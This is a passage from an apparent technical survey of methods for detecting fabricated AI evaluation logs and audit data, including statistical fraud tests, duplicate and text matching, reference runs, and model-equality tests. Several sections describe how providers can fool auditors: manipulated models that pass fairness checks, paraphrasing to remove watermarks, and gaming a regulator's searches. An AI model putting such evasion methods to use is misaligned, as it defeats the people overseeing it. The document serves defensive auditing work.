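The mean of each set of three colony counts was the result that mattered. Someone who wanted a particular mean could write it down as one of the counts, then add and subtract similar amounts to get the other two. For example, one of the specialist's notebook pages lists 93, 100 and 86, which are the mean and two numbers 7 away from it. Genuine counts sometimes follow this pattern too, so Pitt and Hill had to work out how often that happens.

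Pitt and Hill treated the three counts in each set as independent draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. Under this model, the chance that three counts include their own rounded mean peaks at about 40% when the average count is 3, then falls to about 26% at 20 and less than 14% at 100. They used each set's observed mean to estimate its chance, then added up the chances to get the expected number of sets that include their rounded mean.

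In the table, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the data are genuine and the model is right.

| Test | Specialist | Nine colleagues | Outside laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colony counts: sets of three that include their mean | 690 of 1,343 (220 expected); p too small to estimate | 109 of 572 (108 expected); p = 0.47 | 3 of 49 (8 expected); p = 0.99 |
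| Coulter counts: sets of three that include their mean | 173 of 1,716 (98 expected); p = 6.26 × 10⁻¹³ | 36 of 929 (40 expected); p = 0.76 | 0 of 97 and 1 of 120 (about 4 expected in each); p = 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Colony counts: uneven last digits | χ² = 200.7; p too small to estimate | χ² = 1.65; p = 0.996 | χ² = 12.1; p = 0.21 |
| Coulter counts: uneven last digits | χ² = 456.4; p too small to estimate | χ² = 16.0; p = 0.067 | χ² = 9.9 and 4.9; p = 0.36 and 0.84 |
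| Coulter counts: last two digits equal | 636 of 5,155 (12.3%); p < 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 291 of 2,942 (9.9%); p = 0.59 | Not reported |

The colony result holds without a precise estimate of each set's chance of including its mean. Even when Pitt and Hill assumed a 42% chance for every set, which is higher than the model gives for any set, the probability of 690 or more matches was below 2.85 × 10⁻¹². The Coulter result does need the finer calculation, because 10% of the specialist's Coulter sets included their mean when fewer than 6% should have. The expected rate is lower for Coulter counts because they are much larger than colony counts.

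Pitt and Hill concluded that the specialist's data were not genuine experimental data. Their best evidence is probably the comparison with colleagues, because it shows that the same work normally produces numbers that fit the model. A p-value alone rules out chance but not some unusual feature of the laboratory. The comparison is limited, however, because few colleagues were running experiments at the same time as the specialist, and there were fewer data from them. Pitt and Hill also noticed the pattern of means before they designed a test for it, which makes any p-value look stronger than it is. This could hardly explain 690 matches where the model predicts 220.

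This test could work on AI evaluations, since developers often run a benchmark several times and report the average. An auditor with hundreds of sets of three scores could count how many sets contain their own mean. The Poisson model would be wrong for most benchmark scores, so the auditor would need to estimate the expected number another way, perhaps from runs the auditor had watched.

### Digit tests

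The last digit of a large count is usually random. Across many machine counts of several thousand cells each, the totals should therefore end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, but people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits over others.

The usual test is chi-squared (χ²). For each digit, the investigator squares the difference between the observed and expected frequencies and divides by the expected frequency, then adds up the ten results. Each last digit should have appeared about 516 times in the specialist's 5,155 Coulter counts, but 2 appeared 730 times and 4 only 335 times. His counts gave a χ² of 456.4, while genuine data exceed about 21.7 only 1% of the time.

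A very even distribution of digits can also be unusual. The colleagues' colony counts had a χ² of 1.65, and only about 1 genuine dataset in 250 would be that even. Pitt and Hill had no reason to doubt these data, and an investigator who runs enough tests is bound to find some unusual results.

The last digits of token counts and of run times in milliseconds should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9. A forger who uses a random-number generator will easily pass a test for this, and a genuine log may fail it if the software rounds its times to the nearest hundredth of a second. For AI logs, the test is mostly useful for numbers that a person typed in.

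According to Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Investigators have used the law to look for financial and voting fraud. It applies only to numbers that vary over a very wide range, such as from 1 to 1,000,000, and that have no artificial upper or lower limit.

The token counts in a refusal test don't vary enough for Benford's law to apply. If most refusals are between 40 and 90 tokens long, almost no count begins with 1, and an auditor who expected the law to hold would flag genuine data. Bills for a whole company's computing might vary enough, but some experiments suggest that people can invent numbers that follow the law.

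### Too little variation and missing correlations

People who invent results often make them too similar. A social psychology study in the Smeesters case reported standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 for three groups of 15 people. Of 100,000 simulated studies, only 1.21% had spreads this similar.

A related test exposed the anaesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii. In a randomised trial, chance should make the groups of patients differ slightly before treatment, but his groups were too alike. Other researchers raised doubts about his data in 2000. According to Hartgerink and colleagues, an investigation came only after John Carlisle analysed 168 of his papers in 2012, and journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers.

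The same reasoning applies to the refusal test, in which the model supposedly complied 20 times. Suppose the summary table shows one compliance for each of 20 prompts and none for the other 20. By chance, some prompts would usually get two or three. If every prompt is equally likely to get a compliance, the probability that all 20 fall on different prompts is about 0.3%. If the model complies with some prompts more readily than others, the probability is even lower.

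That calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the auditor decided in advance to look for this pattern. The second assumption matters because almost any table contains something unlikely if one searches long enough.

A forger who gets each column of a log right may still get the relationships between columns wrong. In genuine logs, longer answers usually take longer to write. Runs on a busy machine slow down together, so slow runs tend to come in clusters. If a forger adds a separate random delay to each run, the clusters will be missing. But a genuine log may lack these relationships too, for example if most of the time in each run was spent waiting for a tool.

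### How often the tests catch known fabrications

Nobody knows how many fabricated datasets have passed unnoticed, so famous fraud cases can't show how often these tests work. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore paid researchers to fabricate data and compared it with data they had good reason to think was genuine.

In the first study, 39 researchers invented means and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The 36 genuine datasets came from Many Labs, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. In the second study, 28 researchers invented individual results for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The study compared these with 21 genuine datasets. In both studies, the three people whose fabrications were hardest to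 detect won a bonus of $50 in the first study and €100 in the second.

The score in the table is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine dataset. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The last two columns give the number of datasets flagged at p < 0.01, or at p < 0.05 for the last-digit test.

| Test | Study | Score | Fakes flagged | Genuine datasets flagged |
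|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups too alike (men and women) | Anchoring | 0.50 | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
| Too little variation, like compared with like | Anchoring | 0.83 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Too little variation, unlike measurements pooled | Anchoring | 0.54 | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| Effects too large | Anchoring | 0.73–0.76 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Last digits | Stroop | 0.38–0.51 | 2 of 28 at most | 2 of 21 |
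| Benford's law, applied to means | Stroop | 0.02–0.04 | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |
| Correlations unlike those in genuine data | Stroop | 0.55–0.83 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Too little variation | Stroop | 1.00 | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |
| Effects too large | Stroop | 0.98 | No threshold | No threshold |

The digit tests did badly. The last digits of the invented Stroop data were about as evenly distributed as those of the genuine data, and the genuine data nearly always fit Benford's law worse than the invented data did. The test that exposed Fujii did no better than chance here. But the participants were inventing the comparisons this test examines, and it may work better on patterns a forger isn't thinking about.

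Variation was the most informative feature, but only when compared with the variation in genuine data. In the Stroop study it separated the fake datasets from the genuine ones perfectly, but the conventional threshold would have flagged every dataset, including the genuine ones. The anchoring study produced 36 false positives because the preregistered analysis wrongly assumed that quantities as different as a distance in miles and a number of births should have the same spread. Hartgerink and colleagues dropped this assumption only after seeing the results, so the better score of 0.83 needs to be confirmed on new data.

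In the anchoring study, invented effects were harder to detect when the participant had used a random-number generator. Detection scored about 0.60 on average for those participants and 0.80 for the rest. In the Stroop study, using a generator made no consistent difference. Combining several tests did not beat the best single test in the anchoring study, though the tests could be combined in other ways.

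These participants had much less at stake than an AI company would, and they were inventing psychology data, so the scores can't be applied to AI logs. The warning about false positives probably still applies. Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that if 2% of datasets are fabricated, and a test detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of genuine datasets, only 29% of the flagged datasets will be fabricated. They advise against relying on statistics alone.

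### Checklists for clinical trials

Medical reviewers have started to use checklists that combine statistical checks with other warning signs to decide which trials to include. A review that pools many trials can reach a dangerous conclusion if some of them never took place.

One checklist, TRACT (Trustworthiness in Randomised Controlled Trials), covers seven areas: governance, the group of authors, the plausibility of the intervention, the timeframe, dropout rates, patients' characteristics at the start, and outcomes. Several of these are not statistical. For example, a trial that reported recruiting 500 patients in a month at a small clinic would be suspicious even if all its averages were mathematically possible.

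*Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage*, a 2025 review of drugs to prevent bleeding after childbirth, used the TRACT checklist to rate each trial as low, moderate or high risk. One reviewer rated all the trials, and a second checked those rated moderate or high. If a trial's researchers had shared individual patient data, the reviewers applied a separate integrity tool to those data. They classed the trials that did badly as "not meeting trustworthiness criteria", which is a weaker claim than fraud. An AI auditor could likewise refuse to rely on a set of transcripts without claiming that anyone had invented them.

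A newer tool is INSPECT-SR, which Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) presented in *INSPECT-SR*. Its 54 authors include both Brown and Heathers.

It is uncertain how well such checklists separate false trials from genuine ones. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, another 2025 review, accepted trials with a TRACT score of 8 or less and described this threshold as "arbitrary". Even if experts agree on what to look for, measuring a checklist's error rate would require testing it on trials already known to be genuine or false. Hartgerink and colleagues made a similar complaint about Carlisle's method, which he applied to about 5,000 trials without further validation after it succeeded in the Fujii case.

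### False alarms from ordinary software

In a survey or clinical trial, two people rarely give identical answers to a long list of questions, so repeated rows suggest that someone copied them. Near-repeats may mean that someone copied real records and altered them. In the LaCour case, researchers with access to an existing dataset noticed that the suspect data looked like a rescaled version of it.

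Repeated answers are much weaker evidence of fabrication in AI logs than in research data. A model may refuse 50 dangerous requests in identical words, especially if the developer has turned off the randomness in its answers. Matching run times are also common. If 2,000 run times, recorded to the millisecond, are spread randomly and evenly over a 20-second range, about 100 pairs will match. A block of 50 run times that reappears in the same order is much more suspicious, because chance could not plausibly produce it.

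Other normal features of software can look like signs of fabrication:

| What the software does | What looks suspicious | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer each time because randomness is off | Repeated rows; too little variation | Repeat some prompts with the recorded settings |
| Starts a new run every ten seconds | Unnaturally regular start times | Read the scheduler's settings |
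| Cuts off answers at a token limit | Too many counts with the same first and last digits | Repeat the test without the answers that reached the limit |
| Rounds times to whole seconds | Uneven last digits; matching run times | Ask for the original log |
| Records a run twice after a restart | Repeated blocks of rows | Look for a restart at that time in the system log |

Of the checks used in research-fraud cases, the arithmetic ones apply best to AI evaluation logs. A refusal rate has to come from a whole number of refusals, and a token count has to match the text, whether a person or a program made the record. Tests for variation and correlation could be useful if the auditor has genuine logs from a similar system to compare against. Benford's law is unsuitable for most evaluation logs, and repeated answers alone are weak evidence of copying.

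An auditor could create a small control group by watching the developer run part of the refusal test and applying the same checks to those transcripts. If 30% of the watched runs contain repeated answers, a similar share in the supplied files is no reason for suspicion.

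## Comparing supplied data with reference data

Reference data includes transcripts from runs that the auditor watched, lists of known files, public collections of text, and statistics from earlier audits, other developers or the auditor's own runs.

Police investigators have long used lists of known files, and AI developers search their own training data for duplicates. The evidence that these methods work comes from those uses, not from catching false records in AI audits.

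### Lists of known files

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, so a hash works as a fingerprint for a file.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large set of these fingerprints, the *National Software Reference Library (NSRL) Reference Data Set (RDS)*, which covers software that NIST can trace to its source. An investigator can hash the files on a seized computer and look them up in the set. *The National Software Reference Library (NSRL)*, an early overview of the project, explains that a typical desktop computer held 10,000 to 100,000 files, and that investigators set aside the files that matched and examined the rest. A match identifies a file but doesn't prove it harmless, because the set also includes hacking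 tools.

Two different files can have the same hash. *Unique File Identification in the National Software Reference Library* estimates that even if the library doubled in size every year, it would take more than 50 years for this to happen by chance with SHA-1, a common hash function. But researchers have deliberately created such pairs for SHA-1, so an auditor should use a newer function such as SHA-256. The auditor should also check that the list is genuine. NIST tells its users to do this with the digital signature included in the download.

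In an AI audit, the known files could be public test sets, open-source test software and the weights of openly released models. If the developer claims to have used a public set of 40 prompts, the auditor can hash the supplied copy and compare the result with the hash of the publisher's copy. A mismatch could mean that someone replaced the hardest prompts or only saved the file in another format.

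Transcripts are different because a genuine run produces a new file, so a match with a listed file would be suspicious. An auditor who kept the hashes of last year's transcripts would notice if the developer delivered the same files again under new names. The developer could avoid detection by changing the date inside each file. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) notes that ordinary hashes can't find near-duplicates, so auditors need another method for those.

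### Searching for copied text

An auditor can search public text for exact phrases from the supplied records. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool that does this across 45.6 terabytes of text. The paper also reports a search of three large text collections for 24 widely used AI benchmarks, which found significant overlap for 12 of them. An auditor could use such a tool to test a claim that a benchmark was absent from a public dataset, or to check whether supposed customer conversations came from a website.

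Many matches have innocent explanations. Prompts from a public test will appear online, and a model may reproduce a famous text it memorized. Long, unusual passages from the model's answers are therefore better search terms than the prompts.

To find copies with small changes, a program can split each text into overlapping groups of words and measure how many groups two texts share. This measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of groups in both texts divided by the number of distinct groups in either:

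J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "I cannot help with that request" and "I cannot help with this request" each contain four groups of three consecutive words. They share two of the six distinct groups, so their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. One changed word lowers the similarity much less in a longer text. If two 200-word answers differ by one word in the middle, they share 195 of 201 distinct groups, and their similarity is about 0.97.

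Comparing full sets of word groups is slow, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each group an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. It repeats this with other hash functions. The table shows invented numbers from three functions.

| Word group | Found in | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot help | A and B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
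| cannot help with | A and B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| help with that | A | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| with that request | A | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| help with this | B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| with this request | B | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **Smallest for A** | | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Smallest for B** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers agree for one function out of three, which gives an estimate of 0.33. Each of the six groups is equally likely to get the lowest number overall, and the two texts' smallest numbers agree only if that group is one of the two they share, so the probability of agreement equals the Jaccard similarity. With only three functions, it was luck that the estimate matched the true value. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, uses 64 functions and gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/64), which is about 0.06 in this example.

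Even with this shortcut, checking 2,000 transcripts against a billion documents would take two trillion comparisons. Programs therefore split each text's list of smallest numbers into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and compare only pairs that agree on every number in at least one band. The chance that a pair with similarity *s* gets this far is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8 numbers. This setting finds about 77% of pairs with similarity 0.8 and about 99% of pairs at 0.9. The setting in *SomaliWeb v1*, 16 bands of 4, would find almost every pair at 0.8 but also 64% of those at 0.5, leaving many more pairs to check.

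Developers mostly want to remove close copies from their training data, so they can set a high similarity threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an AI developer, gives a threshold of 0.95 for comparing training samples. An auditor looking for disguised copies would need a much lower threshold.

According to the same report, paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can all have low similarity. For example, pasting a 200-word answer into a 2,000-word file gives a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.1. A containment test, which measures how much of the shorter text appears in the longer one, would catch the pasted answer. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a containment test showed that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were at least half contained in the training data, even after near-duplicates were removed.

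None of these searches would find the 1,600 invented transcripts in the refusal test, because a language model wrote them from scratch and there is no original to match.

### What genuine data should look like

If there is no original to compare against, the auditor can still check whether the supplied data is statistically similar to genuine data. The best reference is usually the auditor's own runs of the same model, because figures from an earlier audit may describe an older version, and another developer's model may refuse requests quite differently.

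Suppose the developer reports that its model complied with 1% of the dangerous requests, but the true rate is 6%. The auditor runs each of the 40 prompts five times, for 200 runs, and would expect 2 compliances if the report is accurate and 12 if the true rate is 6%. If the auditor decides in advance to question any result of 7 or more, it has a less than 0.5% chance of questioning an accurate report and about a 96% chance of catching the false one. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the auditor uses the same model and settings as the developer.

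The auditor may be able to have the developer do most of the model runs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor picks a large random set of inputs, the developer reports the result for each, and the auditor reruns a small random sample of them. To shift the claimed rate by *g*, the developer must falsify roughly a share *g* of the results, so rerunning about 1/*g* randomly chosen inputs is likely to expose a false one. Estimating the rate without the developer's help takes about 1/*g*² runs. For an error of one percentage point, the auditor needs hundreds of runs with the developer's help and tens of thousands without it, depending on how certain the auditor wants to be.

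This is a mathematical result, not a trial. It assumes that the developer doesn't change the model during the process. If the two sides score some answers differently, the method works only when *g* is more than twice their average disagreement.

A developer may train many models and present the one that happens to do best on the audited measure. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that retraining with the same code and data would not reveal this, because the developer can leave the other models out of its account.

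### Samples chosen to look representative

Sometimes the reference is the full dataset from which the company chose its sample. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a company could pick a sample that makes its decisions look fair but is hard to distinguish from an honest sample.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a company that gives an auditor a distorted sample of its model's decisions, and a regulator that compares the sample with the full data. The fairness score is the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-off group divided by the rate in the other group. A score of 1 is perfectly fair, and regulators often require at least 0.8. The table gives the highest score the company could reach without failing any of seven statistical tests.

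| Dataset | True score | Best undetected score, 10% sample | Best undetected score, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

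On three of the seven datasets, an unfair model could pass the 0.8 standard unnoticed. Larger samples always made cheating harder, so asking for more data is probably an auditor's simplest defence. To cheat, the company also needed to know which tests the regulator would run, so keeping some of them secret would help.

This experiment is closer to an audit of supplied records than most work on the subject, but it used tables of data about people, not transcripts. The regulator also had the full dataset, which an AI auditor often lacks.

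### Options for validating training data

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from July 2025, consider how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. A country might declare false training data, or data designed to fool other checks. They list four ways to examine it:

- **Frequency analysis.** The inspector compares statistics such as the distribution of tokens with what is normal for that type of data.
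- **Tracing.** The developer shows where a random sample of the data came from. It could give the position of an item in a public dataset, name the third party that supplied it, or hand over the program that generated it.
- **Scoring with a trained model.** The inspector takes a model trained on trusted data and measures how well it predicts the supplied data. A poor score suggests that the data is unlike what the model learned from.
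- **Inspection by a model.** A capable model reads the data and reports anything unexpected or malicious.

Scoring may be the easiest of these for an AI auditor to adopt. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so the auditor can calculate how surprising a text is on average. If the supplied customer messages are far more predictable than any from earlier audits, a program may have written them. This works less well for a model's answers, which are machine-written even when they are genuine. Finding out which model wrote them takes other tests.

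Baker and colleagues warn that honest data can look odd too, because languages and regions differ, developers invent new methods, and some models have unusual uses. Legitimate synthetic data, which a program generates for training, may not resemble ordinary text. If a developer has just gained many customers in Nigeria, a model trained mostly on English could give their Yoruba messages a very poor score. The auditor should compare them with other Yoruba messages before drawing any conclusion.

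The sources used to trace supplied data can also be compromised. Someone might plant material in a public dataset so that a developer can later cite that dataset as the material's source. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only datasets that are old enough to make this impractical, though models might perform worse without recent data.

Baker and colleagues list patterns that genuine training runs should follow. A model's performance should improve with more computing power roughly as it does for other models, and its weights should not change abruptly. It should also remember the most recent training data best. A developer who faked a training log would have to imitate all of these patterns. But the known trends are imprecise and may not hold for new kinds of training, so a genuine run that uses a new method could fail the check. Baker and colleagues present data validation as a supplement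 to other methods and say that it can't verify compliance on its own.

### Why the reference should be secret

A company can prepare for a comparison if it knows which reference data the auditor will use. Meta's Ad Library lets regulators search for fraudulent advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The searches then returned fewer scam advertisements, although Meta had not removed such advertisements systematically.

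*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. An auditor sends questions to a platform whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. The platform uses its true model, *h*ₚ, for its customers but answers the auditor with a manipulated model, *h*ₘ.

The auditor wants to know whether the model treats two groups equally. The unfairness μ(*h*) is the share of one group that gets a "yes" minus the share of the other group that does, and the set of fair models is

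F = {*h* : μ(*h*) = 0}

The auditor also has a labelled dataset *D*ₐ, in which the correct answers are known. A model is believable if its error on this data, *L*(*h*, *D*ₐ), is below a threshold τ:

Hₐ = {*h* : *L*(*h*, *D*ₐ) < τ}

The platform passes if *h*ₘ is in both sets. If its answers are fair but not believable, the auditor flags them as manipulated.

For example, suppose the auditor asks about 50 people in each group. The true model approves 30 people in group A and 20 in group B, so the platform needs to change ten of group B's 30 refusals to approvals. The true model already disagrees with the auditor's labels on 12 people, and six of those errors are among the 30 refusals. If the platform picks ten refusals at random, it will on average correct two errors and create eight. The disagreements would then rise from 12 to 18, and an auditor with a threshold of 15 would flag the platform.

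If the platform has the labels, it can correct the six errors and then change only four correct answers. The disagreements fall to 10. The answers now look fair and match the labels better than the true model's answers do.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a public reference always fails in this way. They assume that at least one model is both fair and believable, since otherwise the auditor would know the platform was unfair without asking. If the platform knows Hₐ, it can find such a model and use it to answer the auditor. The result applies to any reference the platform knows, not just labelled data.

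With a private reference, the platform's best plan is to change as few answers as possible and hope that the result is still believable. Its chance of success depends on the threshold τ and on δ, the distance between the auditor's labels and the nearest fair set of answers. If δ equals τ, the only believable answers that could be fair are exactly at the threshold, and the auditor always detects the manipulation. If the labels are perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never detects it, because moving to the nearest fair model can only bring the platform closer to the labels. Both results assume that the true model is equally likely to be anywhere in the believable set.

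### How much unfairness could a platform hide?

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on two datasets. ACSEmployment contains US census data, and the models predicted whether people in Minnesota had a job. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the models predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling. The researchers manipulated the answers by applying four existing methods for making models fairer only to the auditor's questions.

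Without a check on believability, the platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, which was nearly all of the models' unfairness. The honest models' answers differed from the labels on roughly 10% to 20% of questions, depending on the task.

The experimenters then set τ at the error rate of the best model they had trained for each task, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. For smiling, the unfairness the platform could hide fell towards zero as the number of examples grew. In the other three cases (another photograph attribute and two models of employment), some unfairness remained hidden however many examples the auditor used. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and manipulated answers are easy to notice. In a harder task, a platform can pass off its changes as ordinary mistakes.

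The theory has no false positives because it assumes that every honest model is believable. In practice, an honest platform whose model is slightly worse than the best one would fail this threshold. Raising τ to protect such platforms also makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

Godinot and colleagues suggest also hiding from the platform which answers the auditor reads. The platform answers a large set of questions and commits to its answers, and the auditor then reads only some of them, using a cryptographic method that conceals which ones. To be confident of passing, the platform has to falsify answers across the whole set. The platform is then more likely to change an answer that the auditor already knows, for instance from posing as an ordinary user and asking the same question.

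In one calculation for a dataset on criminal reoffending, a platform hiding half of its racial disparity would have to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the chance of detection would rise from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech dataset with one very small group, it would rise only from 1.5% to 2.8%. These figures come from a formula and assume that each known answer has an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

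### What carries over to supplied logs

These experiments tested false answers to an auditor's questions, not false log files. They used simple classifiers with known correct answers, so the percentages are not evidence about transcripts from a large language model. A developer who delivers logs is describing past runs that the auditor may have had no part in.

Secrecy should matter here for the same reason it does when the auditor chooses which transcripts to trace. The auditor should therefore collect reference runs before asking for the logs, and not reveal which prompts they cover. Keeping the prompts secret is difficult because the developer's servers record every prompt sent to the model. The auditor would need to use ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to the audit.

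Ordinary variation also limits what the auditor can detect. In the earlier example, 200 runs were enough to show that a reported compliance rate of 1% was false when the true rate was 6%. If the true rate were 2%, the same test would detect the false report only about 11% of the time.

An auditor could create known answers in logs of customer use by talking to the model through ordinary accounts. Suppose the auditor holds 20 conversations in March and later asks for all of that month's logs. If the developer removed or altered 10% of the conversations at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the auditor's 20 would be among them. The auditor couldn't do this for the refusal test, because the developer ran it internally and outsiders couldn't add runs.

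## Telling real model output from invented output

Checking whether a language model wrote a text can help identify fake product reviews but not invented AI transcripts, because a model writes the genuine transcripts too. In the refusal test, a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag the 400 genuine transcripts as well as the 1,600 invented ones.

An auditor has to check separately whether any model wrote the text, whether the named model wrote it, and whether it came from the run that the transcript is supposed to record.

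Researchers have tested methods for answering these questions on real language models, so this evidence is closer to AI auditing than the evidence from bank confirmations or invented psychology data. But the tests mostly used openly released models and the commercial services that host them. Nobody appears to have reported how well the methods work on records that a developer supplied for an audit.

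### Did any model write it?

Whether a person or a model wrote a text matters for records that people are supposed to have written, such as incident reports, minutes, customer messages and staff survey answers. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, because machine writing tends to be more predictable than human writing.

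Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do. They measure performance by AUROC, the same kind of score as in the experiments with invented psychology data. Here it is the chance that the detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so guessing again scores 0.5. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine text M and human text H:

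TV(M, H) = max |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

Here E can be any property of a text, and TV is the largest gap between how often the two sources have the same property. If the most revealing property occurs in 30% of machine texts and 10% of human texts, TV is 0.2. The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

This is because being flagged by the detector is also a property of a text, so the rates at which it flags machine and human texts can't differ by more than TV. When TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can therefore catch at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging this maximum over all possible false positive rates gives the formula.

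Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. Their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, fit this expectation, although nobody can measure TV exactly for real text. The bound applies to any two sources of text, so it also limits how well an auditor can tell the named model from another model that imitates it.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. If all the texts come independently from the same source, the distance between a batch of *n* machine texts and a batch of *n* human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. In the example above, about 30 of 100 machine texts would have the revealing property, compared with about 10 of 100 human texts. An auditor who attributed a batch to a machine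 whenever 20 or more texts had the property would misclassify less than 1% of batches of either kind. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

This argument is convincing for a thousand customer messages from a single source, but much less so for one crucial incident report or for a set of 100 reports, five of which a developer invented.

Early detectors were easy to fool. One of OpenAI's detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human articles, caught 100% of machine-written articles, but only 60% after Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase them. Newer detectors can be much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an older open-source one. The best commercial detector made very few errors on medium-length and long passages, while the open-source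 one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing.

Even correctly identifying text as machine-written may tell an auditor little. Many employees use a language model to write up real events, so machine-written minutes don't show that the meeting never happened. Machine-written answers to a staff survey would be more worrying, because the survey is supposed to record what each person thinks.

### Watermarks

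A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding token determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token. The model then chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

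Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 60%. A 200-token answer would then have about 120 green tokens, and unwatermarked text of the same length would reach that number only about 0.3% of the time. A 30-token refusal would have about 18 green tokens, which unwatermarked text would reach about 18% of the time, so an auditor would have to pool many short refusals to detect the watermark.

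Watermarks can also be removed and forged. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times, and the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Just by querying the model, they also learned enough about a watermark to write text themselves that the detector accepted as the model's.

Auditors could use a watermark to detect a refusal that an employee typed by hand. It offers little protection against the developer as an organisation, which has the key and the model and can produce watermarked text at any time.

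### Did the named model write it?

An auditor who can get new answers from the named model can compare them with the supplied ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an early test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*, for customers who wanted to know whether a company was serving the model it advertised.

The test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It averages this count over pairs within the reference answers, pairs within the supplied answers, and pairs with one answer from each set. The test statistic is

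(average within reference) + (average within supplied) − 2 × (average across)

If one model wrote both sets of answers, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If answers agree at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 across the sets, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two sets and redo the calculation.

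Gao and colleagues set the test to wrongly reject an identical model 5% of the time. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The differences included watermarks and quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but its power was only about 75% for some closely related pairs.

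"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Quantization or a setup error can cause such a difference without any intent to cheat, and some of the 11 differed from Meta's weights by more than an entirely different model would. An auditor who finds that supplied transcripts differ from fresh ones should therefore first ask how the developer served the model in each case.

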